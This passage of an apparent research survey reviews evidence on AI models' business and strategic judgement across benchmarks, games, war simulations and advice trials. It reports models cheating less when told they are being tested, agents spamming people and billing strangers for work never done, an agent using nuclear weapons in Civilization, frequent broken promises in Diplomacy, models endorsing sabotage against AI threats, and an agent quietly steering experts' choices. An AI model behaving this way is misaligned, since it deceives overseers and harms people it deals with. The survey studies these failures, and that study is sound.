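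Some experimental evidence suggests that these suspicions change behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when an extra line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author stresses that the work took a couple of days and is very tentative. It also concerns cheating rather than business decisions.

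Anthropic's own safety tests provide similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a model related to Fable 5.2. A grader judged that the model's awareness of a test had affected an actual choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises the company for saying almost nothing about how those choices changed, or by how much.

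A researcher could measure the effect in business simulations by running the same simulated year twice, once with and once without a line saying that the suppliers are artificial. Disguising the test, as Allen and McDonald did by renaming the battery company, might also help. A disguise is harder when the model's training data includes a paper about the benchmark and the whole set-up is recognisable.

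### Fifteen real businesses

Testing models on real businesses avoids the problem of artificial customers. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave three models five new companies each, with $1,000 per company, and left them to earn money from real people. *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) lists the 15 businesses, all of which lost money.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the rules. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website and email, and the model could create other agents to help it. The businesses couldn't send unsolicited messages, had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The test ended after 77 hours.

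| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing buyers. Andon Labs said the model had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought this calculation was based more on pessimism than on data.

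A model that spent nothing would have beaten all of them by breaking even. That is an odd result for a test of business skill, and it comes from measuring profit over such a short time. A new company usually has to spend money to find out whether anyone wants its product. If the test ends before the company can use what it has learned, that spending counts only as a loss.

Fable 5.2's businesses show what the score leaves out. One sold energy-code reports to builders who needed permits. It made four sales worth $316 and lost $134, so it must have spent about $450. At the same average price, and ignoring any cost of producing the extra reports, two more sales would have made it profitable. Its owner would now know that builders will pay about $79 for such a report, which is useful if the business continues. Another business, which offered funeral programmes within a day, took slightly more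 money, $338 from two sales, but lost $503.

Fable 5.2 also turned few of its ad clicks into sales. All 12 sales in the test came through Google ads, and Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable 5.2's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable 5.2's 11 sales therefore came from roughly 650 clicks. At a 4% rate, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue. Total spending was about $1,710, so the five businesses would still have fallen just short of breaking even, before the cost of serving the extra customers.

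Luck matters a great deal with numbers this small. If 1.7% of visitors buy something, a business has about an even chance of making no sales from its first 40 clicks. A slow first day is therefore very little evidence that a product won't sell, and too little reason for a model to drop it. The difference between 11 sales and none is also only weak evidence about which model runs a business better.

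Over its 77 hours, MMM-Bench mainly tested whether a model could pick a product that strangers would buy immediately. Santa-themed services benefited from being on sale in early December, but might have nothing to offer in January. The test was too short for customers to come back, a reputation to form or a competitor to react, and no model had to decide whether to keep funding a product through a bad year. MMM-Bench therefore covers almost the opposite part of strategy from CEO-Bench, where the model can't choose the business but has to deal with the consequences of its decisions for 500 days.

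### An earlier test with fewer rules

A similar experiment suggests that the losses weren't unique to Andon Labs' set-up. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything.

Their behaviour was much worse than in MMM-Bench. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many messages that email providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately. Almost every agent also chose to spend most of its time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

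Telling a model to make as much money as possible in three days encourages this kind of behaviour more than a real owner's instructions would. But the invoices are worrying strategically as well as ethically. A company that bills strangers for work it never did can expect complaints, a closed payment account and possibly a prosecution. The model either did not foresee these consequences, which would all come after the three days were over, or gave them too little weight.

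Bottleneck Labs also published the cost of running the models, which MMM-Bench leaves out. It came to around $2,800, while the seven agents spent about $360 on purchases in the real world. If the computing for Andon Labs' 15 businesses was similarly expensive, their true losses were much larger than the table shows. But computing costs vary widely between models. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which made 93% as much money.

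### A real vending machine that makes money

The best evidence that a model can run a business for a long time comes from a real vending machine, which Andon Labs installed at Anthropic's San Francisco office and let an AI agent run. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that within six months the agent was doing so well that the project became a bit boring. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

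His company estimates that a good human strategy would earn about four times as much as the best model in the simulation. That estimate and his remark can both be true, because the businesses are so different. An office machine has customers a few steps away who already know about it, and many of them work on AI and may enjoy buying from it. The simulated machine stands outdoors, and its suppliers try to cheat it. Petersson has a commercial interest in autonomous businesses, and he gives no accounts to check his remark against.

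Still, a year of real trading is far longer than 77 hours, and by his account the agent's performance improved over the year. The result differs from MMM-Bench partly because people in the office had already chosen the business, the location and the customers, and the agent could correct a bad order of crisps the following week. The pharmacy owner could probably hand over similar work, such as renewing subscriptions or scheduling support, well before trusting a model to decide whether to sign with the hospital group.

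## Can models hold a strategy against rivals who respond?

The vending machine in Anthropic's office had no competitor trying to take its customers. When a rival can respond, the best plan depends on what the rival will do, which the plan can influence.

Suppose the pharmacy-software firm is thinking of raising its prices. It makes a profit of £500,000 a year, which would fall to £300,000 if the wholesaler launched its free product. At higher prices it would make £700,000 without the launch and £300,000 with it. If the chance of a launch is 10% whether or not the firm raises its prices, its expected profit is £480,000 at the old prices and £660,000 at the new ones. But a price rise would annoy the pharmacies and make a launch more attractive to the wholesaler. If it raises the chance of a launch to 60%, the expected profit at the new prices is only £460,000, and the firm should keep its old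 prices.

The wholesaler won't announce its plans, so the owner has to infer them from hints. The wholesaler can also change them once it sees what the firm does. CEO-Bench was harder with a competitor in the market, and rivals are the main difficulty in several other tests.

### Twenty years at a football club

In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model manages a football club in a 16-club league for 20 simulated years. It trades players, negotiates contracts, picks line-ups, and invests in facilities and a youth academy. The simulation pauses for decisions roughly 340 to 400 times. All clubs start with the same budget. A board can fire the model, which then gets up to three restarts at a reduced score.

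The simulation hides each player's true ability, even from the player's own club. Every scout has a permanent bias, so asking the same scout again never removes the error. The transfer market also reacts to the model. A rejected bid raises the seller's secret minimum price, and repeated deals with the same club get more expensive.

The final score combines honours points $H$ (100 for a league title, 20 for a top-four finish), the growth in the club's net worth $V$ and the value of its squad $M$. When all three are positive and the manager completes the 20 years, it is

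$$S=18\ln\left(1+\frac{H}{60}\right)+10\ln\left(1+\frac{V}{40}\right)+6\ln\left(1+\frac{M}{80}\right)$$

The logarithms make each extra success worth less than the last. Four titles are worth about 37 points, and ten are worth about 52.

Fifteen models from mid-2026 played in two settings. In the solo version, each model competed against 15 clubs run by fixed scripts, in three simulated worlds. In the Arena, all 15 models and one script competed in the same league, but only once. The table shows some of the results.

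| Manager | Solo score | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Script that can see the hidden facts | 95.5 | n/a |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 | 76.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 | 47.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2 | 52.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0 | 28.4 |
| Best first-time human | 74.6 | n/a |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.6 | 0.2 |
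| MiniMax M3 | 68.4 | 44.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 | 0.8 |
| Simple script without hidden facts | 17.1 | 0.1 |

Six people who had never played the game tried the solo version. The board permanently fired four of them before year 13. The best played for ten hours and tied with the model ranked 13th of 15, while the others played for between one and a half and five hours. Frontier models therefore play better than most beginners, but nobody knows how they compare with an experienced player. Unlike the models, one person worked out a general rule, to sign every player for the maximum five years, and applied it for the rest of the game, and another dropped a squad-size policy after seeing it fail.

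The Arena is the better test of strategy against rivals, and the models ranked considerably differently in it. Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two tables is about 0.58, where 1 means an identical order. Some of the difference is probably due to luck, since there was only one Arena league.

Early success was also harder to keep in the Arena. In the four best solo runs, the model won the league title and then kept it until the end. In the Arena, ten different models won the title, and the champion kept it in only 2 of 19 seasons because rivals bid for the leader's best players. Fable 5 won only four titles but built the most valuable club. It also adapted to the Arena by making 91 transfer offers, compared with about ten in an entire solo run.

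A shorter test would have produced the wrong winner. In one of the solo worlds, the ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished twelfth.

### What the better managers did

New facilities and young players take years to pay off, so they are poor investments near the end of the game. Fable 5 cut such investments from 2.4 per season to 0.8 in the last four years. Gemini 3.5 Flash increased them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19. Higher-scoring models also left less cash idle and renewed contracts earlier. Fable 5 typically opened talks 18 months before a contract expired, compared with ten months for Opus 4.8.

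The correlations between these three habits and the final score had absolute values of 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45, and each had the same sign in all three worlds. But with only 15 models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.52 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the researchers examined six kinds of behaviour, which made a chance finding more likely. The habits are therefore plausible but unproven reasons for success. The amount of text a model generated had no clear relation to its score.

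Cutting investment near the end partly reflects skill at the test rather than at running a club, because a real club has no final season and keeps needing its facilities and young players.

### Hundreds of rejected bids

None of the models learned the sellers' secret minimum prices. The typical model made 30 offers for every player it signed, while Fable 5 made nine and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 73.

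Cautious bidding is expensive when sellers respond to low bids by raising their price. Suppose a seller would accept £10 million for a player, and a buyer starts at £8 million and adds £250,000 after each refusal. If the seller's minimum stays fixed, the ninth bid succeeds at £10 million. If the minimum rises by £100,000 after every refusal, the buyer needs 15 bids and pays £11.5 million. The buyer still gets the player and so may never notice the extra £1.5 million.

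The script that could see the hidden facts needed only one offer per signing, which no manager without that access could match. A fairer criticism is that the models could have learned, after refusals, to start with higher offers. The human players had trouble too, and one reported angering sellers with low offers and paying more afterwards. Fable 5 made few offers when playing solo, which suggests that it succeeded there mostly by staying out of the market.

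### Notes that grow or disappear

At each decision point in *FM-Bench*, a model gets recent news, access to past results and its own notebook. As in CEO-Bench, its plans and reasons carry over only if it writes them down.

Wang and colleagues measured how much vocabulary each model's notebook shared from the end of one season to the end of the next. A score of 0 means a complete rewrite and 1 means no change. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.91. It kept adding notes without removing old ones, so the current state of the club was hard to find. Claude Sonnet 5 (average 0.20) and Qwen 3.7 Max (0.23) rewrote so much that no long-term plan lasted. Fable 5 (0.39) kept a stable outline of its strategy and updated the facts around it.

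However, the measure is a weak guide to performance. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth in the solo version despite its overgrown notes, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was mid-range on the measure and came last. To find out how much the notes matter, researchers would have to swap or remove them during a run.

Good notes don't guarantee good decisions either. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and in year 19 that it should spend its reserves on young players. It still finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. For comparison, a squad cost at most 100 million credits to assemble at the start.

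### Failing to look at a rival

A model can also lose because it stops paying attention to a competitor. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a blog post by Liam Wilkinson, who builds AI for governments, describes an AI agent playing the strategy game *Civilization VI*. By the middle of the game, the agent had the best trade network on the map and was close to a diplomatic victory. But players can also win through culture, and French culture had been spreading through every city for a hundred turns. By the time the agent noticed, it had no peaceful way to stop France, so it destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons. France still won, but not through culture.

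Wilkinson blames what he calls the sensorium effect. A person playing the game sees the map, warnings and moving armies all at once, but the agent gets only the information it queries through its tools.

In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed 23 complete games of *Civilization VI* that language-model agents played against the game's built-in computer opponents. The agents used models from four families, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and won three games. The researchers also measured each agent's score as a fraction of the winner's, but neither wins nor scores differed enough to rank the models.

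Under their written guidance, the agents were supposed to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but they checked every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the agent made no check in that period. The researchers did not test whether more checking leads to more wins, so the agent might still have lost if it had checked.

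This differs from the missing facts in the owner's two-hundred-word description, because the agent could have obtained the information with a tool it had been told to use. A business could partly fix the problem by sending the agent a regular report on its competitors.

The agents also often failed to follow their own plans. They kept a diary of what they intended to do in the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. They carried out about 58% of these intentions within ten turns and 63% within twenty, counting partly completed actions as half. Some of the rest may have been sensible changes of plan, but the measure can't distinguish these from neglect.

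### What a model knows, says and does

In games with hidden information, researchers can separate what a model infers from how it acts on that inference. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three models whose internal workings researchers can examine. The models played a form of poker, simple two-choice games against an opponent with a hidden strategy, and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues about a secret word that one of them doesn't know.

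As a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded the list $h$ from a middle layer just before the model chose its move. They then fitted a simple formula, essentially a weighted sum

$$\hat z=w\cdot h+b$$

to predict the hidden fact $z$, such as an opponent's card. They fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on some games and tested them on others, leaving the model itself unchanged. Researchers call such a formula a linear probe, and Sobotka and colleagues call its output the model's internal belief. They also asked the model directly what it thought the hidden fact was.

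The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the network. A probe might do the reasoning itself, so they gave a similar formula the raw facts from the prompt. It did no better than chance on two of the three hidden facts they checked, which suggests that the model, rather than the probe, had done the reasoning.

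The internal beliefs became less reliable when the model had to combine several inferences. In the larger models, accuracy in identifying an opponent's type was above 75% when one inference was enough, below 65% when two were needed, and sometimes close to chance with three.

The other was longer play. In one game, the opponent was either a type that chose action A 28% of the time or a type that chose it 63% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing A should multiply the odds of the second type by

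$$\frac{0.63}{0.28}=2.25$$

which would move an even chance to 69%. The models' early updates were close to the right size, but later ones were too small. By round 10, the correlation between the internal updates and the correct ones had fallen below half its starting value. In the poker and Chameleon games this took only three turns. Information about the opponent's moves in the middle rounds was also harder to recover than information about the first and last. A supplier who behaved well at the start and again just before renewal might therefore get away with a bad year in between.

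A second gap is between a model's beliefs and its actions. In about 95% of the two-choice games, the best reply to the model's own internal belief would have earned more than its actual play. For Llama, replying this way would have captured 96% of the possible improvement. The prompt gave the payoffs, so the model only had to compare two weighted averages. Llama also favoured whichever action was labelled "A", much as the order of the options influenced answers in the trendslop experiment.

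Missing information can't explain that gap, because the network already contained a good estimate of what the opponent would do. When the researchers wrote that estimate into the prompt, the model's choices changed but its payoffs did not reliably improve.

The size of the gap in current models is less certain. All three models are fairly small, and the two-choice games required a one-letter answer with no written reasoning. When the researchers gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 space to reason, the models stated much more accurate beliefs and mostly stopped favouring particular letters. GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason first, would have done better by playing the best reply to its stated belief in only 8.5% of two-choice games, but in 28.1% of three-choice games. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) includes three decisions in which a model moved towards a square while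 correctly reporting that it was blocked, but the researchers had deliberately selected failures.

### Promises and threats

The board game Diplomacy adds private negotiation. Seven players compete for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. After talking, they all give orders at the same time, so any promise may be false. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had each model play France in 20 games against copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better.

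The researchers used an AI judge to track promises by four of the models and found that the models broke between 35% and 51% of them. They broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's army, but far fewer of their promises to stay neutral. Some of this may be incompetence rather than deceit, because a failure to act counted as a broken promise and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

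OpenAI's o3 clearly beat Kimi K2 when players couldn't talk, but its lead might have been due to chance when they were allowed to. The researchers suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Game scores also depend partly on the prompt. A small model's wins rose from three in ten to nine in ten after the researchers told it to play aggressively.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the models forecast their opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but regularly went further than announced once the conflict turned nuclear.

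GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one of the games with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Forecasting from past behaviour had worked until the situation changed. Payne can't isolate the effect of deadlines, because the scenarios also differed in other ways, but a business owner runs a similar risk in assuming that a patient rival will stay patient when its funding is about to run out.

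The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a small gesture to surrender, and never used any of them, though they sometimes reduced the violence. This may be because of their training, or because the game required one side to win. The pharmacy owner might need to ask explicitly about giving up a contract, since a model may not suggest it.

The 95% in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) refers to threats, not launches, but each model also used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it deliberately once, and a random accident built into the simulation caused the other two cases.

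With so few games, chance could affect these results considerably. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to make single decisions, with no live opponent, and repeated every question five times. On crisis questions, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and on about a third of the questions no option was chosen more than three times. One run of a war game may therefore show only one of several strategies the same model would follow.

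### From fixed rules to open-ended strategy

Each of these games gives the model a complete set of legal moves and a fixed way to win or score, but a real rival can do something that nobody has listed. The wholesaler might buy the hospital group, hire the pharmacy firm's chief engineer or persuade a regulator to change the rules on prescription software. A model that chooses well among known moves may not think of these. Wang and colleagues also have not tested whether their football rankings carry over to other kinds of management.

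The opponents are also mostly scripts or other language models. A model may predict a rival trained on similar text more easily than a human one, such as a wholesaler who holds a grudge, so success in the Arena could overstate how well Fable 5 would compete with people.

Failures in these games are somewhat more informative. An agent that doesn't check on its rivals, despite having a tool for doing so and a written reminder, is unlikely to do better when nobody has told it what to watch. But some failures come from the set-up and would be easy to fix. A firm's staff would probably mention a rival's new product without being asked, and software could send the model the wholesaler's prices every Monday. Someone would still have to realise, before the wholesaler launched anything, that it was a competitor.

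## What happens when people act on the advice?

The effect of a model's advice depends on which suggestions a person follows and what they would have done without it. A model that plans badly on its own could still help a business owner who knows which of its ideas to ignore. The clearest way to measure the effect is to give an AI adviser to some people at random and compare their results with those of people who didn't get one.

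### A business adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Their businesses ranged from fast-food outlets to poultry farms, and the median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool.

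Half of the owners got free access on WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4. The researchers gave it background on small Kenyan firms, so that it would suggest that an owner who needed money try family, friends or a *chama* (an informal cooperative) rather than venture capital. The adviser answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners got a standard business guide. Both groups therefore received something that might prompt them to think about their firms, or to report better results to please the researchers.

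The firms reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over the next two months. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the firms' results varied), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. That interval excludes the gain of about 0.5 that other experiments had found when people used AI for tasks such as business writing, but it includes the gain that human business training usually brings.

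The average combined different results for owners who had been doing well and those who had been doing badly. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, those who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. The researchers had planned the comparison between these two groups in advance, which makes a fluke less likely, but they also compared owners by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT and did not correct for running several tests.

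The 2024 version attributed the split to struggling owners asking for help with harder problems. The published version instead attributes it to owners choosing different parts of the advice to implement. Differences in the questions and the advice don't appear to explain it.

A small invented example shows how the same advice could have opposite effects. Suppose the adviser makes five suggestions, two of which would raise monthly profit by £10 and three of which would lower it by £10. An owner who picks a good one with probability $q$ gains on average

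$$10q-10(1-q)=20q-10$$

An owner who picks at random has $q=0.4$ and loses £2, while one who recognises a good suggestion 80% of the time gains £6. This is a problem for anyone who wants an adviser to make up for poor judgement, because the owner needs judgement to choose from the list.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a better model might make fewer bad suggestions, so the size of these effects may be different today. Two months is also a short time to judge a strategy, and many of the owners' questions were about everyday matters such as raising healthy chickens.

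*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports a newer trial, in which some students practised with an AI tool called Vantage before writing a business plan. The 36 students who used it averaged 67.6%, and the 16 who didn't averaged 60.5%. If practice made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. The trial measured the quality of the plans rather than the profits of any business, and practising a skill with a model isn't quite the same as taking its advice.

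### Executives and the Nvidia share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders ran a shorter experiment, reported in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Harvard Business Review, 2025). They showed nearly 300 executives and managers the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then question ChatGPT, and the others talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

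Some of the optimism may have come from the model. Nvidia's price had been soaring, and *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked to forecast returns put too much weight on recent performance, even though share-price movements tend to reverse over short periods. The models make this mistake even though they have learned about the research on this kind of bias, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green. Better prompts reduced the bias only modestly.

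The finding about accuracy is less secure than the finding about confidence. All 300 people were forecasting Nvidia's share price over the same month, so the study tested only once whether optimism was justified. If the price had jumped that month, the ChatGPT users might have had the better forecasts, but the finding that they were more confident would still hold.

The best AI forecasting systems have since caught up with top human forecasters on standard questions, so an executive who asked one for a probability today would probably get a more accurate answer. But the experiment tested conversations in which the executives decided what to ask and what to conclude, and a more accurate model doesn't necessarily improve their questions or conclusions.

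The kind of task matters too. In a 2023 experiment by the consulting firm BCG, people who used GPT-4 did 40% better at creative product innovation than people working without it, and 23% worse at solving a business problem.

### Do models judge business plans as well as experts do?

The evidence is more favourable when a model judges an existing plan. In their essay on AI and strategy, Csaszar and colleagues cite two studies, Csaszar and co-authors (2024) and Doshi and co-authors (2025), as early signs that models can write and assess strategic proposals about as well as experienced professionals. In these studies, models' ratings of business plans came close to those of experts, especially when the researchers combined many judgements.

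Combining ratings helps because some errors cancel out. Suppose a single rating typically misses the experts' score by $\sigma$ points, and the errors of any two ratings have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $n$ ratings then typically misses by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 10 and the errors are unrelated, averaging 20 ratings reduces the typical miss to 2.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical miss falls only to 7.2, and more ratings can't bring it below 7.1. Averaging can remove errors that come from the wording of a question or the order of the plans, but not a preference that all the models share, such as the one for differentiation in the trendslop experiment.

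Agreement with experts is useful in itself, since a founder could get something like an expert panel's opinion in minutes. But it doesn't show that the models can pick the plans that will succeed, because nobody knows how the plans would have turned out. Let $a$ be the correlation between the models' ratings and the experts', and $b$ the correlation between the experts' ratings and the plans' eventual success. The correlation between the models' ratings and success can be anywhere in the range

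$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Suppose the correlation between the models' ratings and the experts' ratings, $a$, is 0.8, and the correlation between the experts' ratings and the plans' results, $b$, is only 0.2 because early plans are hard to judge. The correlation between the models' ratings and the results could then be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.75. If the models' departures from the experts are pure noise, it is 0.16, which makes the models slightly worse than the experts. If the departures reflect something experts miss, the models could be far better. Only the plans' results can show which is true, so the University of Michigan's crowdfunding test, where the researchers knew which projects had succeeded, is stronger evidence of business judgement than any agreement with experts.

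### Analysts who followed a coin toss

When an owner delegates a whole analysis to an agent, the agent makes many small choices about method. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of how much those choices matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran the trial and report the results in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

In one study, 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should offer its subsidised advisory service to every farm or end it. The analysis involved four choices that competent analysts could make differently. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists these choices, which include whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to weight farms equally or by production.

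Choices like these can settle the recommendation. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Suppose the service raised yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs by 4%. Yield per unit of cost then rose by only

$$\frac{1.06}{1.04}-1\approx 1.9\%$$

so the service passes on one measure and fails on the other.

For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it. On the four choices of method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

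The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could plausibly be chance. But in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the agent's leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The agent seldom had to change an analyst's existing opinion. It stated its position first in 77% of the decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), and in 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. Afterwards, just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

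Both options were reasonable each time, so the trial doesn't show that experts accept bad advice. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. The researchers had also told the agent to take a side, and an agent without that instruction might push less hard.

The agent also made the work much better. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. So giving up the agent would be a poor way to avoid its influence. KIberblick suggests that people write down which way they lean before asking, then request the best argument for the other side.

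A separate Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code found a clear division of labour, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. Under that arrangement, the pharmacy owner would decide whether to sign the hospital contract and leave the spreadsheet to the agent. The farming trial suggests that the agent's choices in the spreadsheet may still determine what the owner decides. For example, a spreadsheet that counts only three years of revenue may favour signing, while one that includes the cost of losing pharmacies in years four and five might not.

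### When rivals get the same advice

Good advice can become bad if every competitor follows it. In the farming trial, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned side to argue.

Suppose five pharmacy-software firms are each considering a product for hospitals. The market would bring in £6 million of profit before entry costs, shared equally among the firms that enter, and entering costs each firm £2 million. A single entrant gains £4 million. Two gain £1 million each, three break even, and five lose £800,000 each.

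If five firms each hire a different consultant, and each consultant independently recommends entry 40% of the time, a firm that enters will usually meet one or two rivals and gains about £770,000 on average. If all five firms instead ask the same model, which also recommends entry 40% of the time but gives every firm the same answer, a firm that enters always meets four rivals and loses £800,000. The model's estimate of the market's size may be perfectly accurate, but its recommendation leaves out the effect of giving the same advice to the other four firms.

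The danger depends on whether the firms want the same limited thing. If a model tells all five to back up their data, nobody loses. Firms can also watch each other and hold back when a market fills up, and they copied one another's strategies long before they could ask a model. A shared model adds the risk that they all move at once, each believing its advice is private.

Giving a model a different persona may not restore the lost variety. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), agents built to represent particular people gave answers that were more alike than those people's own. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested two coding agents on a question that many teams of social scientists had already studied, whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Prior beliefs were a major reason the human teams' estimates differed. When the experimenters gave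 the agents an anti-immigration belief, both agents' average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. This is reassuring for anyone worried about biased research, but it also suggests that a board that asks one model to play several directors may not hear the range of opinions it hopes for.

### Similar views about the future of AI

Consulting models from different companies may not provide much variety either. Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, asked models about decisions such as how to run a leading AI company and how to divide charitable funding. The models' preferences were surprisingly similar on many questions.

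The models were fairly accepting of digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even when people had not chosen this. They generally accepted that people might hand decisions over to AI in return for large enough gains in welfare, but rejected bargains with AI systems that had escaped human control. They tended to prefer a world with several centres of power to one dominated by a single AI, and largely agreed on which causes to fund.

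The models' answers differed more on how much authority people should keep, where Anthropic's models stood out, and on how to enforce a pause in AI development. Some answers endorsed extreme measures, including sabotage, to prevent perceived threats from AI.

Gundlach calls the evaluation exploratory. It took about two weeks and was designed to cost less than $20 to run, and the answers have not yet been tested for robustness. OpenAI's Astra helped word the questions, which might have influenced the results. Even changing the order of the options altered models' answers about business strategy, so the details of any one preference deserve little trust.

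The similarity across companies matters more, if it holds up in larger tests. A foundation that asks three models where to give its money and gets the same answer from each may conclude that the case for it is strong. If the models learned that answer from much the same text, the second and third opinions add little to the first. Unlike a business plan, a view about the far future can't be checked against results in time to correct it.

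### Military headquarters and AI laboratories

Militaries have begun using AI to help make decisions. NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System had reached full operational capability, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Headquarters staff used the system in exercises to follow events and decide faster. About 550 people worked with it at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. The US Department of Defense lists decision support and operational planning among its priorities for adopting AI faster.

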